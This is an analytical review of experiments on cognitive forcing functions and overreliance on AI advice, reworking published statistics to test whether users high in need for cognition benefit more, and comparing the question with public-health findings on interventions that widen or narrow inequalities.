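When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and raised correct answers by 19, both statistically significant changes. People's own errors hardly changed, so those who stopped following the AI mostly seem to have found the right ingredient. But accuracy on these questions was 41 points lower with the simple designs than with no AI, and forcing made up slightly less than half of that difference, so people with forcing were still far less accurate than people with no AI.

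Forcing did not improve overall performance. The calculated row suggests that people did about 5 points worse with forcing when the AI was right. That loss, on nine questions, cancels most of the 19-point gain on the three where the AI was wrong. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have had an overreliance rate of 100% but found the right ingredient 75% of the time, more often than any group in the table. Forcing could still be justified if a tool's wrong suggestions did more harm than its right ones did good, but all questions counted equally in this task.

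Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance only in the choice of which ingredient to remove. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who followed its whole suggestion, including the replacement ingredient, fell from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

### Results for people high and low in need for cognition

Participants answered a four-item NFC questionnaire after the first block. Buçinca and colleagues divided them at the median score and compared the simple and forcing designs separately in each half. They described this as an audit for intervention-generated inequality, a gap that grows because a measure helps an already advantaged group more. These are the results when the AI was wrong:

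| Outcome | NFC half | Simple explainable AI | Forcing | Change in points | Test within the half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | High | 8% | 29% | +21 | p = .0002 |
| | Low | 9% | 26% | +17 | p = .003 |
| Fully correct | High | 2% | 11% | +9 | p = .002 |
| | Low | 3% | 6% | +3 | not significant |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | High | 77% | 57% | −20 | p = .004 |
| | Low | 50% | 37% | −13 | not significant |
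| Chose a different wrong ingredient | High | 16% | 15% | −1 | not significant |
| | Low | 38% | 39% | +1 | not significant |

Cognitive forcing helped the high-NFC and low-NFC halves find the right ingredient by similar amounts. The case that it helped high-NFC participants more therefore depends on the results for fully correct decisions and overreliance.

The difference in fully correct decisions seems to come more from choosing the replacement than from catching the AI's error. With forcing, high-NFC participants who found the right ingredient also picked its best replacement about 38% of the time (11/29), compared with 23% for low-NFC participants (6/26). The AI's advice was useless at this step because its suggested replacements were for a different ingredient. If low-NFC participants had chosen replacements as well as high-NFC participants did, about 10% of their decisions would have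 been fully correct, close to the 11% for high-NFC participants. However, these rates come from only a few dozen decisions in each half.

High-NFC participants also followed the AI's wrong suggestions much more often than low-NFC participants. The gap was 27 percentage points with the simple designs and 20 with forcing, each more than two and a half times its approximate standard error. Even with forcing, high-NFC participants overrelied more (57%) than low-NFC participants did without it (50%). Ibrahim and colleagues cite the experiment for the opposite finding.

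However, low-NFC participants were not better at spotting the AI's errors. With the simple designs, the two halves found the right ingredient about equally often (8% and 9%). When low-NFC participants did not follow the AI's wrong suggestion, they usually chose another wrong ingredient, so their lower overreliance rate mostly reflects their own mistakes.

### Skill or inattention?

One possible reason for these mistakes is that low-NFC participants knew less about food. Medical researchers disagree about how far missing knowledge explains diagnostic errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that these errors often come from biased reasoning instead. But Norman (2016) says in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. If missing knowledge is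 the problem, a pause will not help much, because someone who thinks carrots have more carbohydrate than rice can still think so after waiting 30 seconds.

But poor knowledge of food should make people depend more on the AI, and low-NFC participants seem to have used it less, even when it was right. For the simple designs, on questions the AI got right, the calculation above gives about 85% of high-NFC participants and 57% of low-NFC participants finding the right ingredient. The AI displayed the answer on the screen, so even people who knew nothing about carbohydrates could have copied it. More than 40% of low-NFC participants did not, which suggests that many of them were not reading the screen, had misunderstood the task or trusted their own mistaken judgement.

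To estimate the effect of inattention alone, suppose low-NFC participants picked at random from ten ingredients on 40% of questions and behaved exactly like high-NFC participants on the other 60%. A random pick has a 10% chance of being right, a 10% chance of matching the AI's error and an 80% chance of being another mistake. The predicted overreliance rate with the simple designs is then 0.6 × 77% + 0.4 × 10% = 50%.

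| AI wrong | High NFC, observed | Low NFC, predicted | Low NFC, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: found the right ingredient | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Simple: chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 50% | 50% |
| Simple: chose a different wrong ingredient | 16% | 42% | 38% |
| Forcing: found the right ingredient | 29% | 21% | 26% |
| Forcing: chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 57% | 38% | 37% |
| Forcing: chose a different wrong ingredient | 15% | 41% | 39% |

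The 40% is a guess chosen to match the overreliance rate with the simple designs, so that row fits automatically. The rest of the table wasn't guaranteed to fit, but every other row is within 5 points of the observed figure. The model also predicts that low-NFC participants would find the right ingredient on 44% of all questions with the simple designs and 45% with forcing. The observed figures were 45% and 44%.

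If this is roughly what happened, differences in motivation aren't needed to explain the smaller effects in the low-NFC half, because an interface cannot change the answers of people who are choosing at random. Forcing reduced overreliance by 20 points among high-NFC participants. The same effect on 60% of questions would give a reduction of 12 points, close to the 13 observed in the low-NFC half.

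Inattention on this scale is possible. Buçinca and colleagues removed 49 of 260 people for choosing absent ingredients in more than 55% of questions, but if half the ingredients on a typical list were absent, someone choosing at random would pick an absent one about half the time and could easily stay in the sample. Still, the good fit does not prove that inattention was the cause. Low-NFC participants may have been trying but misunderstanding, or may have trusted their own poor knowledge over the AI's advice. Each half's accuracy without AI would help separate these explanations, but the paper gives that figure only for the whole sample.

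Jessica Hullman (2022), a computer scientist, wrote on a statistics blog that results like the experiment's average result can be disappointing, because they suggest that interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions. She also warned that simple "stop and think" findings can hide differences in why people are thoughtless and how they respond to an intervention. A follow-up comment, apparently also hers, suggests using the effect of forcing to estimate how much attention alone can achieve, and comparing more elaborate remedies with it. By that standard, a new kind of explanation tested on the meal task should do better than a 30-second wait with the old explanation. Otherwise, its benefit may come only from making people stop and look.

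### Did forcing help high-NFC participants more?

Buçinca and colleagues base their claim of moderation on a separate test within each half and report no interaction test. Comparing the results of two separate tests can easily mislead. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would dismiss. The corresponding estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, a gap of 1.5. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between them has a standard error 1.4 times as large as either estimate's, because both are uncertain. The gap is therefore only about 1.1 times its own standard error, which chance would often produce. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern made this point in a paper that *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*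 summarises.

The published means and standard errors are enough for an approximate version of the missing test. It starts with the difference between the two gains:

difference in gain = (forcing − simple, high NFC) − (forcing − simple, low NFC)

If the four means are independent, the standard error of this difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For finding the right ingredient, each mean has a standard error of 0.04:

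difference in gain = (0.29 − 0.08) − (0.26 − 0.09) = 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04  
standard error = √(0.04² + 0.04² + 0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.08

The estimated extra benefit for high-NFC participants is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to +20. The same calculation gives these results for all three outcomes, counting a fall in overreliance as a gain:

| AI wrong | Gain, high NFC | Gain, low NFC | Difference | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval | p |
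|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.20 | .62 |
| Fully correct | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.14 | .13 |
| Less overreliance | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.15 to 0.29 | .53 |

None of the differences is clearly above zero. All three favour high-NFC participants, but they describe the same decisions, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence. The intervals are also wide enough to include substantial differences between the groups. On overreliance, for instance, the benefit of forcing for high-NFC participants could have been anywhere from 15 points smaller to 29 points larger than for low-NFC participants. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether forcing helps high-NFC people more.

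This reworked test relies on several approximations. It treats the four means as independent, but some participants used both a simple and a forcing design. If pairs of designs were assigned evenly, about 18% of the 199 participants did so. The paper's F statistics adjust for this overlap because they come from a model that accounts for repeated answers by the same person. With only two designs to compare, the standard error of the gain is the gain divided by √F. For finding the right ingredient, this gives 0.21/√14.75 = 0.055 in the high-NFC half and 0.17/√9.39 = 0.055 in the low-NFC half. The combined standard error is 0.078, almost the same as before. It also hardly changes for the other outcomes, at 0.042 for fully correct decisions and 0.107 for overreliance.

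Rounding is a bigger problem for fully correct decisions because the percentages are so small. The difference of 0.06 is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, but with unrounded figures it could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.2 standard errors, and a value above 2 would be significant. The low-NFC rate with forcing is also listed as 6% in one of the paper's tables and 7% in another. If the true value is close to 6.5%, the difference is at most about 1.6 standard errors from zero. Buçinca and colleagues could determine whether the difference is significant by running the interaction test on their original data.

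### What the median split loses

A median split treats someone just above the median the same as the person with the highest NFC in the sample, but differently from a nearly identical person just below it. If the benefit of forcing rises steadily with NFC, the split discards much of the evidence for this. It also hides any failure limited to the 10% of people who most dislike thinking, because their results would be averaged with those of the next 40%.

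The median split will also put some people in the wrong half. Buçinca and colleagues used the four statements that best represent the full NFC scale. Based on the earlier estimates for short forms, these four should have a reliability of about 0.80 to 0.86. If scores are normally distributed, a perfect measure would move between 12% and 15% of participants to the other half. These errors tend to make the halves look more alike than they are.

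A minor limitation is that participants rated their enjoyment of thinking after completing a block with one of the designs. NFC is meant to be stable, but a frustrating block might have led some people to rate themselves lower, which would have moved them into the low-NFC half.

A better analysis would keep each person's NFC score as it is and include the interface, the score and their interaction in one model. The interaction would estimate how much the benefit of forcing changes with each point of NFC. Buçinca and colleagues already used models that account for repeated answers from the same person, so this would have been a small change.

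### Why the sample was too small

Even the best analysis would have struggled with 199 participants. To estimate the average effect of an intervention, researchers compare two groups, each with half of the sample. To estimate an interaction with a two-way split, they compare four groups, each with a quarter. If *s* is the standard deviation of the outcome and *n* is the total number of people, each in one group only, the standard errors are:

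average effect: √(*s*²/(*n*/2) + *s*²/(*n*/2)) = 2*s*/√*n*  
interaction: √(4 × *s*²/(*n*/4)) = 4*s*/√*n*

The interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect. The meal experiment matches this closely, with a standard error of about 0.039 for the average effect of forcing on finding the right ingredient and 0.078 for the difference in that effect between the halves.

Interactions are also usually smaller than average effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) assumes they are half as large. Doubling the standard error requires four times as many people, and halving the effect multiplies this by four again, which gives the 16 in the title. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have about an 11% chance of detecting an interaction half as large.

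The number of participants needed also depends on the form of the interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes cases where an effect reverses in the second group, disappears or only becomes smaller. The last type usually needs the largest samples. Forcing clearly helped low-NFC participants find the right ingredient, so any moderation of that outcome would probably be of this type.

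To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, researchers need it to be about 2.8 standard errors in size. For finding the right ingredient, this means a difference of about 22 points between the halves, larger than the 19-point average effect of forcing. If the true differences equalled the estimated ones, a similar experiment would need these numbers of participants:

| Outcome | Estimated difference | Participants needed |
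|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 6 points | about 700 |
| Less overreliance | 7 points | about 3,900 |
| Found the right ingredient | 4 points | about 6,200 |

Giving each person more than three wrong suggestions per design would reduce these numbers somewhat. Later experiments have tested whether the pattern appears in other tasks, with mixed results.

### What participants thought of forcing

After each block, participants rated the interface from 1 to 5. Across the whole sample, they found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the simple ones, but they did not trust or like them significantly less. The NFC halves responded differently:

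| Average rating | High NFC, simple | High NFC, forcing | Low NFC, simple | Low NFC, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| Found the task difficult | 2.50 | 2.70 | 3.27 | 2.96 |
| Found the system complex | 2.64 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 3.11 |

High-NFC participants trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less and found them more complex, while low-NFC participants' ratings did not change significantly. This is surprising, since high-NFC people enjoy thinking and the designs made them think. High-NFC participants may have noticed more of the AI's errors with forcing, which would be a good reason to trust it less, or they may have disliked an interface that slowed down thinking they were willing to do anyway.

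Ratings need the same interaction test as performance. For trust, the difference between the halves is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. For wanting to use the system, high-NFC ratings fell by 0.31 and low-NFC ratings rose by 0.13. That difference of 0.44 is 1.7 to 2.0 standard errors from zero, depending on whether we use the published standard errors or the F statistics. The evidence that NFC changes how much people like forcing is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence that it changes how much forcing helps them, but it is still borderline. With three performance measures and four ratings, one result this large would not be surprising even if NFC affected none of them.

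## Later tests of who benefits from friction and explanations

The 2021 forcing experiment included too few people to settle whether forcing helps users high in need for cognition (NFC) more than others. Communications of the ACM nevertheless reports, without this caveat, that people already inclined to reason benefited most. Researchers have since tried other ways of making people think, such as withholding part of an explanation or asking questions about an AI's plan. Few tested whether a trait changed the effect, and those who did got mixed results.

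### Explanations that save work

An explanation can save users the trouble of working out why an AI suggested something, which might suit people who dislike effortful thinking. In an early study, *To Explain or not to Explain*, Millecamp, Htun and colleagues (2019) built a music recommender on Spotify's data and had each participant use it with and without explanations, which were charts comparing the recommended songs. Low-NFC users seemed to gain more from the explanations than high-NFC users did.

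A song recommendation has no right answer, so the researchers looked at how people used and perceived the system. Gains on these measures don't show that overreliance fell. Explanations that make a low-NFC user more comfortable with a music recommender might make the same person more willing to accept a mistake from a medical one. Still, the result suggests that NFC can change how people respond to explanations, and that people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily benefit most.

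### Explanations that leave work to the user

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested an explanation that users had to think about before they could use it. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first question tested what participants already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested what they had learned. For comparison, the same participants got no AI help on some randomly chosen facts and saw only whether their answer was right.

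| What the AI provided | Participants | Better decisions with help | More learning than with right-or-wrong feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 251 | yes | no |
| Recommendation and explanation after the participant's own answer | 268 | yes | no |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 221, then 300 in a replication | yes | yes |

The condition in the middle row uses the same idea as the "update" design in the 2021 experiment. People who had already committed to an answer still learned nothing measurable from the explanation, so answering first does not guarantee that people study the AI's explanation afterwards. Participants who saw only the explanation had to work out for themselves how the fact about avocados applied to the two meals. Gajos and Mamykina attribute the learning to this extra step, but they inferred deeper engagement from the learning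 and did not measure it directly.

Their experiments cannot show whether the design reduces overreliance, because the simulated AI was always right. Participants heard that it was right "most of the time but not always", but someone who accepted every recommendation would have got every assisted question right. An explanation without a recommendation could also mislead people when it is false. A participant who reasons carefully from the false claim that avocados contain almost no fat will choose the wrong meal. The results are averages over all participants, so they also do not show whether people who enjoy thinking learned more.

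A partial explanation is a compromise in which the AI still makes a suggestion but gives only some of its reasons. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) say this forces users to reconstruct the missing information, and they list it among approaches that have reduced overreliance. The main test is *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), in which de Jong, Paananen and colleagues gave 264 people a shortest-path task and 210 people a text-correction task. In the first task, for instance, a full explanation could list the length of every route and a partial one the lengths of only a few, leaving the user to add up the rest.

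De Jong and colleagues also found that high-NFC users gained more from explanations, the opposite of the music result. Both results can be true, because a person may enjoy an explanation without using it to find an error. But gaining more from explanations is different from gaining more from forcing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full explanation reduces overreliance by 10 percentage points for high-NFC users and 4 for low-NFC users, and that forcing users to think by withholding part of it reduces overreliance by another 5 points for both. NFC then moderates the effect of explanations but not the effect of forcing. To show that forcing favours high-NFC users, researchers would have to compare the change from full to partial explanations in the two groups.

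### An interaction test in which low-NFC users gained more

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) directly tested whether NFC changes the effect of an explanation on overreliance. They combined data from two of their earlier experiments, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 screened job candidates. Participants saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and one of two types of explanation. A local explanation showed how much each detail of the application, such as the applicant's credit history, counted for or against it. A model-centric explanation gave rules or a summary of how the AI makes decisions.

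When the AI was wrong and displayed low confidence, local explanations seemed to make low-NFC participants less likely to copy its mistake and high-NFC participants more likely to. For low-NFC participants, a local explanation multiplied the odds of copying the mistake by 0.39. The interaction had an odds ratio of 5.16 (p = .041), so a local explanation roughly doubled the odds for high-NFC participants (0.39 × 5.16 ≈ 2).

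Neither change is significant by itself (p = .10 for the low-NFC group and, calculated from the published standard errors, about .2 for the high-NFC group). The interaction can still be significant because it tests the difference between the two changes, which go in opposite directions. The 2021 experiment had the reverse problem.

The interaction is nevertheless weak evidence. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 25, and the analysis includes only 133 decisions. Each participant in the loan experiment judged eight applications, balanced by whether the AI was right and whether its confidence was high. If the balance was complete, each person saw two cases with a wrong, unconfident AI, so that experiment alone would have produced 292 such decisions. Cau and Spano may have kept only people with very high or very low NFC scores, since the heading of their results mentions NFC "tails",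 but they describe a median split in their methods section and use a continuous score in their statistical model. The p-value was .041, so a different analytic choice could easily have made the result non-significant.

The published percentages are also hard to reconcile with the regression:

| Share who copied the AI's mistake | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low NFC, as stated in the text | 28% | 11% |
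| Low NFC, calculated from the regression | 81% | 62% |
| High NFC, as stated in the text | 17% | 24% |
| High NFC, calculated from the regression | 67% | 80% |

The direction is the same in both versions, but the levels differ greatly. The regression uses the hiring task as its baseline, so the percentages in the text may describe the loan task, where people perhaps copied the AI much less. The paper doesn't list the coefficient for the task, which would show whether this is the explanation.

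Cau and Spano call the analysis confirmatory, but they had already analysed both datasets for other purposes. They report that they had found no overall effect of NFC on accuracy in the loan experiment, and that NFC had not reduced overreliance in the hiring experiment. The new result appeared after they selected two of the explanation types and the cases where the AI was wrong and unconfident. It should be tested in a new experiment before anyone designs software around it.

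It might plausibly hold up because a local explanation gives a reader specific details to think about, and those details support the AI's answer even when the answer is wrong. Someone who enjoys thinking may spend more time on them and find more reasons to agree. A low-NFC user may take from the same explanation only that the applicant's credit history looks bad. But Cau and Spano did not record what participants read, so this is speculation.

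When the AI was right, local explanations improved decisions overall (odds ratio 1.46), but the paper reports no test of whether this benefit depended on NFC. The net effect for each group is therefore unknown. For example, high-NFC users might lose a little when the AI is wrong but gain more when it is right.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues asked users questions about the AI's work rather than imposing a wait, which leaves people free to think about anything. They recruited 214 people for writing tasks such as analysing product reviews, tidying up council meeting minutes and summarising a news article. For each task, an AI produced a plan of up to six steps and a draft that followed it. Participants rated how ready the output was for use, answered the questions assigned to their group, rated it again and wrote feedback for the AI.

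The **assumptions** prompt asked participants to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI must have assumed about the project. They could choose from suggested answers or write their own. The **what-if** prompt asked them to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. One group answered both prompts in turn, and a control group clicked a button to proceed.

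In three of the five tasks, the researchers planted an error in the plan, which carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, another lacked a necessary step, and the third included irrelevant steps. The researchers read each participant's feedback and counted overreliance when the person accepted the output despite the error. This measure depends on skill as well as caution, since a participant could read the plan closely and still miss the error.

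Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, and the difference between them was significant (p = .008 after correction for multiple comparisons). Neither prompt differed significantly from the control group in this comparison. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance, but the comparison shows only that overreliance was lower with it than with the what-if prompt. The what-if prompt asked people to imagine a failure, which may have distracted them from errors already in the plan.

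In interviews, 12 other participants thought aloud while they worked. Both prompts often led them to return to the source documents, including people who had barely looked at them before. This provides some direct evidence of checking, which most studies of overreliance lack. The paper does not break down these observations by NFC, and 12 people would be too few for a meaningful comparison.

### What open-minded thinking and NFC predicted

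Ghosh and colleagues measured NFC with the six-item form. They also measured actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view, consider alternatives fairly and change one's mind when the evidence is good. It differs from NFC because a person can enjoy thinking hard but use that effort only to defend what they already believe. The open-minded thinking questionnaire has 13 statements, each rated from 1 to 6.

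Their main model of accuracy includes the prompt, the task, both traits and participants' experience of AI. As published, it shows that higher scores for actively open-minded thinking were associated with lower accuracy in judging the AI's work (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.86). Higher NFC was associated with slightly higher accuracy, but not significantly (1.21, 0.98 to 1.48, p = .07). It would be odd if people who look for evidence against their views were worse at finding errors, and there is good reason to suspect that the outcome is reversed in the model.

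The sign of a problem is that the model's accuracy rates reverse the observed order of the four groups. Participants given the assumptions prompt were the most accurate in the raw data, followed by those given both prompts, the control group and those given the what-if prompt. The model puts them in exactly the opposite order:

| Group | Participants | Rank in the raw data | Accuracy according to the model | Accuracy if the model predicts mistakes |
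|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both prompts | 59 | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| No prompt | 60 | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 50 | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The results for the tasks are reversed in the same way. In the raw data, people were less accurate when the plan contained an error, but in the model those tasks have higher odds of accuracy. The paper also describes the model's results as consistent with the raw ones, and says in one place that the assumptions prompt made incorrect judgements less likely. All of this would make sense if the model predicts mistakes instead of correct answers.

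If so, both trait results change direction. An odds ratio of 0.72 for making a mistake equals 1/0.72, or 1.39, for being right. Starting from 50% accuracy, one more point of actively open-minded thinking would raise accuracy to 58%, rather than lower it to 42% as in the published reading. Higher NFC would go with slightly lower accuracy (odds ratio 1/1.21 = 0.83), again without reaching significance. The authors could resolve this by checking their code. Until then, the study is poor evidence that either trait helps or harms.

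The reversal also affects the conclusion about the assumptions prompt. If the model predicts mistakes, the prompt more than halved the odds of a mistake compared with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). However, the paper also reports p = .33 for the same comparison after adjusting for multiple tests. The adjustment should have given about .01, so one of these figures is probably wrong or belongs to a different pair of groups.

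A separate model predicted whether participants changed their rating of the AI's output after the prompt. It doesn't seem to have the same problem, because its highest and lowest groups match those in the raw data. Participants higher in actively open-minded thinking were less likely to change their ratings (odds ratio 0.60, p < .001), which is surprising because the trait involves changing one's mind. They may have judged the output more carefully at the start and had less reason to reconsider. That would fit the reversed reading of the accuracy model, but the paper does not report how accurate the first ratings were. NFC had no significant effect on whether participants changed their ratings.

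These are all average effects of the traits. Ghosh and colleagues also tested moderation by letting the effect of each prompt vary with participants' characteristics. This did not significantly improve the fit of their models, either for accuracy (p = .27) or for changed ratings (p = .08). Reversing the coding of the outcome would not change these results.

This is some evidence against large differences in who benefits, but we can learn little from it about NFC specifically, because each test covers many interactions at once. The test for changed ratings covers 15, which combine three prompts with five characteristics: NFC, actively open-minded thinking, and familiarity with, use of and trust in AI tools. It could miss a real interaction between NFC and one prompt if the other 14 were close to zero. The accuracy test covers nine interactions, enough for three characteristics, and the paper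 doesn't identify which three. A separate test of the interaction between NFC and the assumptions prompt would have been more informative.

### Advice on request and after disagreement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) shows how an on-demand design like the one in the 2021 experiment can fail. In the first experiment, 80 people judged whether each of 160 pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI that was right 92.5% of the time gave its answer next to the photographs in half of the trials. In the other half, participants saw its answer only if they pressed a key.

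They asked for advice in 26.5% of the trials where it was optional. The published odds ratios give these approximate chances of a right answer for a typical participant and pair of faces:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice always shown | 96% | 69% |
| Advice optional, participant asked | 97% | 62% |
| Advice optional, participant did not ask | 94% | 81% |

People seem to have asked the AI when they were unsure, and then followed its answer whether it was right or wrong. Making advice optional protected them from wrong advice mostly when they felt confident enough not to ask. But in those cases they also missed corrections from an AI that was usually right, and overall accuracy did not improve.

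The 62% for requested advice is not significantly below the 69% for advice that was always shown. It is also partly a result of which trials people chose to ask about, since people who ask about the hardest pairs will do worse simply because those pairs are harder. The experiment shows that relying on people to request advice is a poor safeguard, because they ask when they are least able to judge the answer, but it does not prove that asking makes them more gullible.

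In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could also ask for its similarity score for the two faces. They asked in 19.9% of cases when the AI was wrong and 12.0% when it was right, and those who asked followed the AI less often. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people request advice when they are undecided but request a similarity score when they doubt the advice. When the AI was right, people were less accurate in the cases where they asked for the score, and when it was wrong, any improvement was too small to detect.

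The third experiment made participants answer first and showed the AI's answer only if it disagreed. Among 86 people, final accuracy with this design was 93.2%, about the same as the AI alone, and not significantly better than when the advice was always on the screen. Whether the design reduces overreliance depends on the definition. The AI was wrong on three of the 40 pairs in each condition, which makes 258 decisions per design:

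| When the AI was wrong | Advice always shown | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matched the AI's mistake, so no advice appeared | – | 26% |
| Switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one | – | 12% |
| Final answer matched the AI's mistake | 28% | 38% |

Kokje and colleagues report that overreliance was lower with the conditional design, because they count only the 12% who saw wrong advice and gave in to it. If every final answer that matched the AI's mistake is counted, overreliance was higher with the conditional design, and people were significantly less accurate on the face pairs that the AI got wrong. The software shows nothing when a person and the AI make the same mistake, so the person isn't prompted to look again. It also shows people the AI's answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. However, the experiment included only nine such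 pairs, and other faces might give different results.

Kokje and colleagues describe a demographic questionnaire but no measure of NFC or cognitive reflection, so their study cannot show whether either trait predicts who asks for advice or who gives in to it. Either trait could affect both behaviors.

### Which studies tested moderation

The evidence does not show that friction reliably helps people high in NFC more than others. Most of the direct tests found no detectable difference between high-NFC and low-NFC users. The only significant interaction among them favoured low-NFC users, and it came from a small, selective analysis. The trait results all concern NFC or actively open-minded thinking, so these studies did not test whether people high in cognitive reflection gain more from forcing. This section includes Shaw and Nave's experiment with an optional chatbot because it tested whether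 a time limit, which makes thinking harder instead of encouraging it, affected high-NFC and low-NFC users differently.

| Study | Design | Trait | Interaction between trait and design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millecamp and colleagues | Music recommendations with or without explanations | NFC | difference between users reported | Low-NFC users seemed to gain more, but the task had no wrong answers |
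| Buçinca and colleagues | Three forcing designs against immediate explanations | NFC | not tested, separate tests in each half | Reworked difference in overreliance not significant (p = .53) |
| De Jong and colleagues | Partial explanations | NFC | difference between users reported for explanations | High-NFC users gained more from explanations |
| Cau and Spano | Local against model-centric explanations | NFC | tested | Local explanations helped low-NFC users and misled high-NFC users (p = .041) |
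| Ghosh and colleagues | Questions about an AI's plan | NFC, actively open-minded thinking and others | tested jointly | No significant difference in accuracy (p = .27) or changed ratings (p = .08) |
| Shaw and Nave | Time limit with an optional chatbot | NFC | tested | No detectable difference in consulting the AI (p = .61) or following it (p = .58) |
| Kokje and colleagues | Advice on request or after disagreement | none | not tested | No evidence about either trait |

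## When friction widens the gap between users, and when it narrows it

Experiments have not settled whether friction helps people high in need for cognition (NFC) more than others, but we can still work out when it would widen the gap between users. Public-health researchers have long faced the same problem with measures that help people on average but help the better-off most.

### Unequal gains in public health

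Veinot, Mitchell and Ancker (2018) warn in *Good intentions are not enough* that health software can produce intervention-generated inequality, the kind of widening gap that Buçinca and colleagues looked for in their experiment. In Veinot and colleagues' model, summarised in *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion*, a gap can open at four stages: access to the intervention, uptake, adherence and effectiveness. One group can therefore benefit more than another even when both use the intervention equally. *Inequalities in the uptake of, adherence to and effectiveness of behavioural weight management programmes* gives the example of a programme that does not suit one group's culture or circumstances.

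Folic acid, which reduces the risk of neural tube defects in a fetus, is a well-documented case. In September 1995, a mass media campaign began promoting it in the Netherlands. According to de Walle, van der Pal and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of mass media campaign to reduce socioeconomic differences in women's awareness*, the campaign put special emphasis on reaching women of low socioeconomic status. But de Walle and de Jong-van den Berg, in *Growing gap in folic acid intake with respect to level of education*, surveyed pregnant women every two years and found that the difference in intake between education levels grew between 1995 and 2003. Surveys like these cannot prove that the campaign widened the gap, but they do show that its emphasis on disadvantaged women did not stop the gap from growing.

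How a measure reaches people seems to affect whether it widens or narrows the gap between them. Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues, in *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, looked at 12 systematic reviews and found that a national media campaign widened the gap in folic acid use, while free supplements narrowed it. Each finding comes from a single study. *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries* adds that the gap stayed about the same where a local campaign ran alongside the national one.

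Software can also narrow a gap. Milanfar, Soulsby and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Enrollment in Patient Portal Systems Mitigates the Digital Divide in Healthcare*, studied a San Francisco hospital system that began texting adult patients a link to join its online portal, so they no longer had to look for an access code in their paperwork. Judging from the published slopes, enrolment then grew about 4.4 times as fast as before among Latinx patients and 1.2 times as fast among White patients, though the gap did not disappear. The texts started in March 2020, so the pandemic may explain part of the change, but the gap did not narrow similarly among children, whose families did not get the texts.

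The portal link removed work, whereas a cognitive forcing function adds it. *Commonly cited approaches to reducing health inequalities* explains that measures relying on individual effort can widen gaps because people with more resources are better able to take part. *Are interventions to promote healthy eating equally effective for all?* suggests that measures which bypass voluntary behaviour change may narrow them. A forcing function makes the pause compulsory but still relies on users' own effort to find the error. Compulsion doesn't guarantee equal results, since Lorenc and colleagues found that workplace smoking bans tended to widen inequalities.

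Lorenc and colleagues also warn that unequal benefits do not always create or widen an inequality. Several ethnic minorities in Britain smoke less than the white population, so a measure that reduced smoking most among white people would not leave those minorities further behind. The same caution applies to the meal experiment, where Buçinca and colleagues treated high-NFC participants as the privileged group. These participants did make more fully correct decisions (44% against 23%, with the simple and forcing designs combined), but they also followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient more often. They were worse off on that measure, so any extra benefit they got from forcing would have narrowed the gap.

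### Checking an answer and finding its error

To catch an AI's error, a person has to check the answer and the check has to succeed:

chance of catching an error = chance of checking × chance that a check finds the error

Suppose high-NFC users check 50% of answers and find 80% of the errors in the answers they check. Low-NFC users check 20% and find 40%. Without forcing, the high-NFC group catches 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of errors and the low-NFC group 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. A forcing function then raises checking to 90% in both groups. All these numbers are invented, but they show how the gap could grow even though low-NFC users changed their behaviour more:

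| Low-NFC users' finding rate | Checking with forcing (high, low) | Caught before (high, low) | Gap before | Caught with forcing (high, low) | Gap with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90%, 90% | 40%, 8% | 32 points | 72%, 36% | 36 points |
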